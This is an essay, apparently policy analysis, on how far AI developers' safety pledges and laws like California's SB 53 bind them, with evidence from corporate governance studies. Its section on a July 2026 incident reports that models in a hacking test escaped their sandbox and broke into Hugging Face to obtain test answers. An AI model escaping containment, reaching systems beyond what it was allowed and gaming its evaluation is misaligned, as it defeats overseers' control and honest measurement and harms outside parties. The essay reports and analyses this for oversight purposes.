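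A forecast of how many days the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities leaves out part of the delay's value, because slowing AI down was not its main purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop a foreign government from stealing the model, the delay will have been worthwhile even if those capabilities arrive on almost the same date. Outsiders will find that difficult to judge, because a company cannot publish the details of its security without weakening it.

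Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, which would have added more than $100 billion to its market value. Share prices move for many reasons, and Anthropic's had just fallen below their offer price. But if investors reward a developer for looking careful, a delay is a smaller sacrifice than Amodei's description suggests, and weaker evidence of what the company would do if caution seriously harmed its business.

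Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a pause is a sacrifice or simply suits the company's schedule. One reader of a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and needed its computers for the next stage of work on them anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a sham. Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly an employee's access and may be able to see what the computers are doing. In January, though, Anthropic alone will decide whether its security is good enough to start.

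## Laws that hold AI companies to their published safety rules

Since January 2026, Californian law has required large AI developers to follow their own published safety rules. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires each developer to write a safety framework but lets the developer decide most of its contents. The state can fine a developer that breaks its framework or misdescribes its compliance.

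Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside biologists will test every new model before release. If the developer skips the tests, it breaks the law, and if it also falsely announces that the biologists approved the model, it commits a second violation. If the framework had promised outside tests only "where appropriate", releasing the model without them might not break the law.

California chose this design after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, set out the reasoning. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, and AI changes so fast that detailed rules might entrench the wrong precautions, so the state lets companies choose their precautions and checks whether they take them. (One of the report's writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic.)

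### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. The full set of duties applies only to developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers must report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but only large developers can be fined under the Act.

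A large developer's framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects model weights, and how it handles risks from models it uses internally. The subjects all concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

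The developer can change its framework without anyone's approval, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Read literally, this would let a company loosen a rule on 1 March, release a model under the looser rule on 2 March, and publish the change and its justification on 31 March.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office will publish yearly summaries without company names, so customers cannot use them to decide which developer to avoid.

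Employees are more likely than officials to notice when a company skips a test. SB 53 bars developers from punishing or silencing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. OpenAI's old exit agreements would have been much riskier to enforce under such a rule.

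These protections cover only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility. An engineer on another team who heard about a skipped test would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law. The Act protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but it does not list outside safety evaluators. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with such evaluators, according to *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball). OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies.

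### A fine worth forty minutes of revenue

Only the attorney general can sue for the Act's penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic's reported annual revenue in February 2026 was $14 billion, or more than $1 million every 40 minutes.

Under the test q × L ≥ G, a $1 million fine with a 50% chance of punishment deters only breaches worth $500,000 or less. The hypothetical developer in the discussion of bonds would lose $3 billion by delaying a model for four months. A court would have to find 3,000 violations for the fines to match that amount, and the Act does not explain how to count violations. If a judge counted one violation for each day the model was on sale, the fines for four months would total about $120 million, or 4% of what the company gained by not delaying.

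L includes more than the fine, because a developer could also lose customers and government contracts if a court ruled that it broke its safety rules. SB 53 also leaves other laws in force. The attorney general could probably cite a developer's violation of its framework in a suit under California's general law on business practices, which allows a judge to order changes. SB 53 itself does not provide for such orders against a developer that is ignoring its framework.

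The Act probably does more to raise q. It requires companies to write down their rules and risk assessments, gives some insiders a safe way to report a breach, and gives one official the right to act on it.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken California's AI safety law came five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model that it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that at that risk level the framework required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI said it was "confident in" its compliance (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new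 AI safety law*).

OpenAI's defence depended on a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model. In the note, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and conceded that readers might think any internal use of a High-risk cyber model required the safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when the hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

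The evidence for that belief was weak. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The same document reports that American government testers saw the model still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours. Persisting with an assigned task differs from pursuing a plan of one's own, but the two are similar enough that OpenAI should have had a better test of autonomy. OpenAI also wrote that its monitoring of internal use would not have been an adequate safeguard against these risks, because it checked the model's work only afterwards. If the Midas Project's reading was right, OpenAI would have had difficulty showing that it had complied.

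Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents, did not find the wording ambiguous. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such excuse for breaking the framework, so a court might have had to decide what the framework meant. In contract disputes, judges often read an unclear term against whoever wrote it. That approach would give developers a reason to write clearly here, but if judges instead accepted a developer's later explanation, vague wording would protect the developer.

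OpenAI could have avoided the argument by changing the framework before the release. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026, no lawsuit or penalty over the model had become public.

### The escape that nobody had to report

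In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack. It had switched off their usual safety filters and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated test environment. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models exploited an unknown flaw in the one service that connected the sandbox to the outside. They then broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find the answers to their test. OpenAI disclosed this voluntarily, because the incident did not fit SB 53's definitions:

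| What counts as a critical safety incident | The July escape |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, that causes death or injury | No reported injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Far below the Act's threshold |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, and materially raises catastrophic risk | Happened during a hacking test |

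The last category is less clear than the others. OpenAI designed the test to provoke hacking but did not ask the models to leave the sandbox, so an official might argue that the exception for tests did not apply. The official would still have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI and materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

OpenAI's duty to follow its framework did cover internal work. Nolan (2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean...*) quoted several specialists who thought the models had reached the framework's highest danger level, "Critical". OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nolan called this promise voluntary, but SB 53 had required large developers to comply with their frameworks since January. Whether the models had reached the threshold was again open to dispute, because the definition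 refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and nobody outside OpenAI knew how severe the exploited flaws were.

In August OpenAI said that another model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security. That is roughly how a framework is supposed to work, but OpenAI had just suffered a public scandal and might have paused even without a framework.

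That month OpenAI also asked California to extend the law to models still in training or under evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that developers would have had to monitor these models for serious incidents, including a model breaking through another organisation's security to reach confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger security requirements throughout development. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, the head of an AI software company objected that the extra staff and technology required would burden smaller rivals and protect OpenAI from competition. OpenAI had made a similar argument against state rules a year earlier.

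OpenAI had a legitimate reason to want its competitors bound. It said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". If every developer had to adopt them, a company that cut corners would gain less of a lead, so G would fall for all of them. SB 53 does little to lower G as long as each company can choose how demanding its framework is.

The request arrived in the last days of the legislative session, and the amendments do not appear to have passed. In November, Singer and colleagues wrote that California still needed fuller reporting of serious incidents. The state adopted two other laws in September, which OpenAI supported. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems and the other creates a registry of auditors by 2029. Independent auditors could make a breach much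 easier to prove if developers give them enough access.

### New York, the European Union and the Federal Trade Commission

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows SB 53 and takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of the 15 days in SB 53, and creates a state office to oversee developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed set these maximums at $10 million and $30 million.

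The European Union can impose larger penalties on larger companies. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice under which developers do this partly by writing and following a safety framework. A developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines.

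The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act, without any special law on AI, against a company that makes a claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A developer that advertised safety tests it had not run could be liable even if no law required the tests. This could give some force to the non-binding safety commitments that developers made to the White House in autumn 2026, if a company falsely claimed to be following them.

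For a company with $14 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalties compare as follows:

| Law | Maximum penalty | For this company |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $420 million |
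| FTC deception law | Usually no fine for a first deception; fines for breaking a later order | Depends on the number of violations |

The FTC's two-stage process worked slowly against Facebook. In 2011 the company settled charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then allowed others to see it. The settlement led to an order against further deception. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for violating that order. Its share price still rose on the day the figure leaked.

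Deception law also fits some safety promises badly. The FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and a customer who buys a coding assistant may not care whether the developer promised to pause training at some future danger level. A company that openly withdraws a promise before acting against it is also hard to accuse of deception. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly asked about safety incidents and safeguards, among other things, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

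### Do enforceable promises shrink?

If it is illegal for a company to break its published safety framework, its lawyers have a reason to remove any commitment it might fail to keep. A developer that once promised to finish its safety tests before every release might promise only to "consider" testing, and would then comply fully with a framework that requires almost nothing.

Some of the evidence fits this prediction. The AI Safety Index from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, cited by KQED, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Anthropic withdrew its pledge in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. In the same month, OpenAI responded to the problem with its framework's wording by saying that future versions would state the narrower meaning explicitly.

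But the trend began before SB 53. In April 2025, five months before Newsom signed the law, OpenAI gave itself permission to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. None of the main reasons Anthropic gave for its change concerned legal liability. The small fine is another reason to doubt that SB 53 caused much of the retreat, since a company that would hardly notice losing $1 million has little need to rewrite its policy to avoid it. Fear of a damaging lawsuit is a more plausible motive, and the European fines give companies much more reason to worry.

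A company can also try to limit its legal exposure by keeping its most ambitious promises out of the document it publishes to comply with the law. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which then contained the pledge to pause, as a voluntary document. This makes it less likely that SB 53 drove the withdrawal of the pledge two months later. The separation may not protect a company completely, because SB 53 forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in.

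A shorter list of promises could still be an improvement if outsiders could rely on it. A hospital deciding whether to use a model would learn more from one test the developer was certain to run than from ten it might skip. But a $1 million fine does not make even a short list reliable when the developer can gain billions by breaking it.

The state can stop companies from weakening their safety frameworks by setting minimum requirements itself, though it may choose the wrong ones. California has begun to do this. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that the governor had told agencies in September to draft new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024, including a "kill switch". In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the next steps towards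 mandatory safety standards and oversight.

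## Evidence from larger samples of firms

Famous cases can mislead because companies that keep their promises for decades rarely make the news. OpenAI's board crisis and the quarrel at Ben & Jerry's drew coverage because something went wrong. Studies that cover every company of a given kind avoid this problem. AI developers are too few and too new for such studies, so the evidence comes from older firms, most of which grew more slowly and needed less money.

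### Leaders who were free to protect workers

More than thirty American states have passed constituency statutes, which let directors consider workers, suppliers and local communities as well as shareholders when they decide whether to sell a company. In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2021) examined whether directors used this freedom. They read the merger agreements for 110 sales of listed companies to private equity firms between 2000 and 2019, all covered by such statutes. Sales to private equity firms make a good test because these buyers have strong reasons to cut costs, including by cutting jobs.

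Critics objected that most of these sales took place before business leaders began to endorse wider duties. *Stakeholder Capitalism in the Time of COVID* (2023), by the same three scholars, therefore covers all 122 acquisitions of listed American companies for more than $1 billion between April 2020 and March 2022, regardless of state or type of buyer.

| | Private equity buyouts, 2000–2019 | Large acquisitions, 2020–2022 |
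|---|---|---|
| Deals | 110 | 122 |
| Average premium over the share price | 30% | 37% |
| Average payments to the executive team, besides gains on their shares | $24 million | $61 million |
| Limits on layoffs | Five deals at most | No firm limits; non-binding pledges in 2% |
| Protection for suppliers or creditors | None | None |
| Pledge to keep a headquarters in place | 8% | 8% |
| Agreements that stopped workers and communities from enforcing their terms | 94% | 100% |

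The leaders could bargain, since they got the buyer to raise its price in 78% of the buyouts. They also knew that jobs were at risk, because company statements or press reports had acknowledged or hinted at cuts in about three quarters of the later deals. Yet none of those 122 agreements promised a payment to workers who lost their jobs. Many did let shareholders enforce payment for their shares and executives enforce their own protection against lawsuits.

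Such a payment would have been affordable. The companies in the later sample employed almost 650,000 people. If one in ten had lost their job and received $50,000, these payments would have totalled about $3.3 billion. Shareholders gained more than $200 billion from the premiums, and the executives made about $20 billion from their shares and other payments.

Bebchuk and colleagues tested several innocent explanations for why the deals contained so few protections. The 24 companies whose bonds investors treated as safe did no more for their workers than the others, which suggests that desperation to sell was not the reason. Protections were just as scarce in 59 deals that shareholders approved easily, so the risk of shareholders voting down a lower price does not seem to explain it either. Delaware law often requires directors who are selling a company to seek the highest price, so the researchers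 also examined 37 deals that this rule could not affect. Pledges to keep a headquarters were more common in those deals, at 22%, but only two of the deals offered workers anything, and no worker could have enforced what was offered.

The simplest explanation is that the leaders had no reason to act. They stood to gain from a high price, and nobody could punish them for ignoring the workforce, so L was close to zero in the test q × L ≥ G. Permission to protect someone is therefore a weak safeguard unless the holder also has a motive to use it.

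Both studies counted contract terms but did not track what happened to the workers. Some buyers may have treated staff well without promising to, and some workers had contracts of their own. A sale is also a last period, like the final round in Klein and Leffler's model. Many of the leaders leave afterwards and no longer need anyone's goodwill, whereas those running a continuing business still do. *A Test of Stakeholder Governance*, an interview study of executives at large listed companies, raises the possibility that the pandemic made companies more attentive to employees and communities by exposing how much they depended on both.

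An AI developer depends heavily on its researchers, who can protect themselves by threatening to leave, but much less on the strangers whom a dangerous model might harm. The strangers' position is closer to that of the workers in these deals. However, AI developers have mostly raised money rather than been acquired, and the studies cannot show how directors behave in a funding round. They also don't test directors chosen by people with no financial stake, as most of Anthropic's are.

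### The 2019 Business Roundtable statement

The Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, had held since 1997 that corporations exist mainly to serve shareholders. In August 2019 it published a statement on the purpose of a corporation, in which 181 chief executives committed themselves to "deliver value" to customers, employees, suppliers and communities too.

Colvin (2021) reports in *America's top CEOs didn't live up to their promises in Business Roundtable* that Bebchuk and Tallarita searched the documents of 136 listed companies whose chief executives had signed the Business Roundtable statement. Most of the companies still put shareholders first in their governance guidelines, and almost none had bylaws that required leaders to consider anyone else. Shareholders at 27 of the companies proposed putting the statement into practice. About half of those companies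 asked the regulator for permission to keep the proposal off the ballot, and management opposed every proposal that reached a vote. Many companies argued that they already did what the statement required.

The Business Roundtable called the thesis "deeply flawed". It said its members believed that a business cannot reward shareholders for long unless it invests in everyone else it depends on, an approach that is consistent with existing law and requires no new bylaws. This is a fair objection to a study of documents, since a company can improve its factories without amending its guidelines. But in making it, the Roundtable also conceded that the statement added no duty that anyone could enforce.

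The signatories' conduct is a better test. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compares 141 listed signatories with other companies, weighted to resemble them in size, industry and other respects. According to a database of federal penalties above $5,000, signatories were 21 percentage points more likely than their peers to have broken a federal rule in 2018 or 2020. They were 14 points more likely to have broken a labour law and 11 points more likely to have broken an environmental law. They also emitted more carbon per dollar of revenue. None of these gaps narrowed after the companies signed.

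The period after signing was short and included the pandemic, so slower improvements would not appear. Inspectors may also visit prominent companies more often. The study found no reliable difference between signatories and their peers in the most serious matters, such as large settlements over pay or discrimination.

*CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* (Dammann and Lawrence, 2024) provides the strongest evidence in the signatories' favour. Signatories were slightly more likely than other listed companies to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. They also had better environmental and social ratings when they signed, and their scores for the treatment of employees and communities later improved.

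The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that signatories had good ratings, but cite evidence that such ratings depend more on how much a company discloses than on how it behaves. Disclosure cannot explain the departures from Russia, but leaving was highly public and customers and staff were watching, whereas few people read lists of workplace safety fines. Columbia Business School's summary of the penalties study suggests relying on customers until somebody can enforce such pledges, and cites the boycotts of Nike over child labour.

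The statement was much vaguer than many AI safety pledges, which name particular tests or documents, so its record may make those pledges look worse than they are. The signatories were also mostly large, established companies that did not have to choose between keeping the pledge and raising the money to survive. A developer that needs tens of billions of dollars a year has a stronger temptation to break its pledge, but these studies don't measure how much stronger.

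### Companies owned by foundations

Thomsen and Kavadis (2022) define an industrial foundation as a self-governing body that has no owners and owns a company. Usually a founder donates shares in an existing business and cannot take them back. Bosch and Rolex have owners of this kind. Industrial foundations are most common in Denmark, where their companies employ about 5% of the workforce.

Such a foundation could make a company's long-term promises more credible. Nobody at the foundation can pocket the profit from breaking them, and its charter usually requires it to keep the company going. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, compared 394 foundation-owned Danish firms with tens of thousands of others between 2003 and 2012. After allowing for size, industry and profitability, they found these differences:

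| Foundation-owned firms | Against all other firms | Against family firms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of assets financed by owners' money rather than debt | 11 points higher | 6 points higher |
| Managers leaving each year, per firm | 0.07 fewer | 0.03 fewer |
| Chance of closing or merging into another firm | Lower | No clear difference |
| Index of long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.012 higher | 0.010 higher |

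The firms were financially cautious and kept their managers longer. But after a year of losses, this difference in retention disappeared, and they lost more managers than family firms did. This somewhat eases the concern that guardians with no money at stake will be too lazy to act.

The evidence that foundation-owned firms behave differently in other ways is weaker. The gap of about 0.01 on the index, which combines nine measures of investment, employment and finance, is tiny. On the employment measures alone, foundation-owned firms did not differ reliably from the rest. Earlier studies generally found that they do well on profitability and stock market value, so nonprofit ownership does not seem to ruin a business.

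The most striking result is Thomsen and colleagues' estimate that a foundation-owned firm had a 30% chance of lasting more than 40 years, against 10% for other firms. But founders tend to donate companies that have already succeeded. Suppose that 40 of every 100 new firms reach their twentieth year and 10 reach their fortieth, whoever owns them. If founders set up foundations only in year 20, a quarter of the firms that foundations receive will reach year 40, compared with a tenth of all new firms. This selection could produce most of the reported gap even if foundations had no effect. The foundation-owned firms were also much larger, with 817 employees on average against 38, and the survival estimate is not adjusted for size.

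Thomsen and colleagues' *Corrigendum* (2019) disclosed that nine industrial foundations had helped to pay for the research project, a fact the original article had left out. This funding does not make the results wrong.

An AI developer would have particular trouble copying the Danish model. Thomsen and colleagues note that foundations dislike diluting their ownership, so their companies depend on their own profits and may find outside capital expensive. Anthropic could not have funded its growth from profits. Shares with extra votes ease the problem. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk with just over a quarter of its capital and about three quarters of its votes, much as the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI with a minority of its shares. But Novo Nordisk could fund decades of growth largely from earnings. If a company needs new money every year, its foundation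 has to keep investors willing to provide it, however many votes the foundation holds.

### Public benefit corporations

The balancing duty that Anthropic and OpenAI took on as public benefit corporations sounds stronger than the permission in a constituency statute. There is little evidence on whether this duty changes what companies do.

Comparing benefit corporations with ordinary ones would not isolate the effect of the legal form, because founders who choose it probably care more about their mission to begin with. Nothing arbitrary, like the renewal dates in Boomhower's Texas study, determines which of two similar companies becomes a benefit corporation.

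Stockholders have brought very few lawsuits to enforce the duty, and no Delaware court appears to have ruled that directors struck the wrong balance. This may be because directors have behaved well, but one would also expect few cases because the duty is easy to meet and few stockholders have any reason to enforce it. Under Delaware law, a director satisfies the duty by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of sound judgment would approve it.

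Leaving the form has also become easier. Until 2020, a Delaware public benefit corporation needed approval from the holders of two thirds of its voting shares to become an ordinary company. Delaware then removed that requirement, so a simple majority is enough unless the company's charter requires more. Stockholders with 60% of the votes can now end the commitment, which the other 40% could once have prevented. The same reform made it easier for ordinary companies to adopt the form, and some boards may be willing to try it only because they can leave. As with the two safety agreements in Bangladesh, a weaker commitment may attract more companies.

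Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, but the company gave up that status in May 2024, while Musk was in a legal dispute with OpenAI over OpenAI's mission. According to The Decoder, Nevada law had required xAI to have an outsider assess its social impact every year and to publish a report. CNBC later found the change in state records, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. It had gone largely unnoticed for more than a year, and in May 2025 Fortune (2025) still named xAI among the AI companies that had chosen the form.

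One company's decision to give up benefit corporation status is weak evidence of how often others will, but it shows that a company can do so with few consequences. xAI announced $6 billion of new investment in the same month that it dropped the status, so the change evidently did not stop it from raising money. Nobody outside the company had a vote, and customers could hardly object to a change they had not heard about. OpenAI would find it harder to abandon its mission so quietly, because it must first notify California's attorney general.
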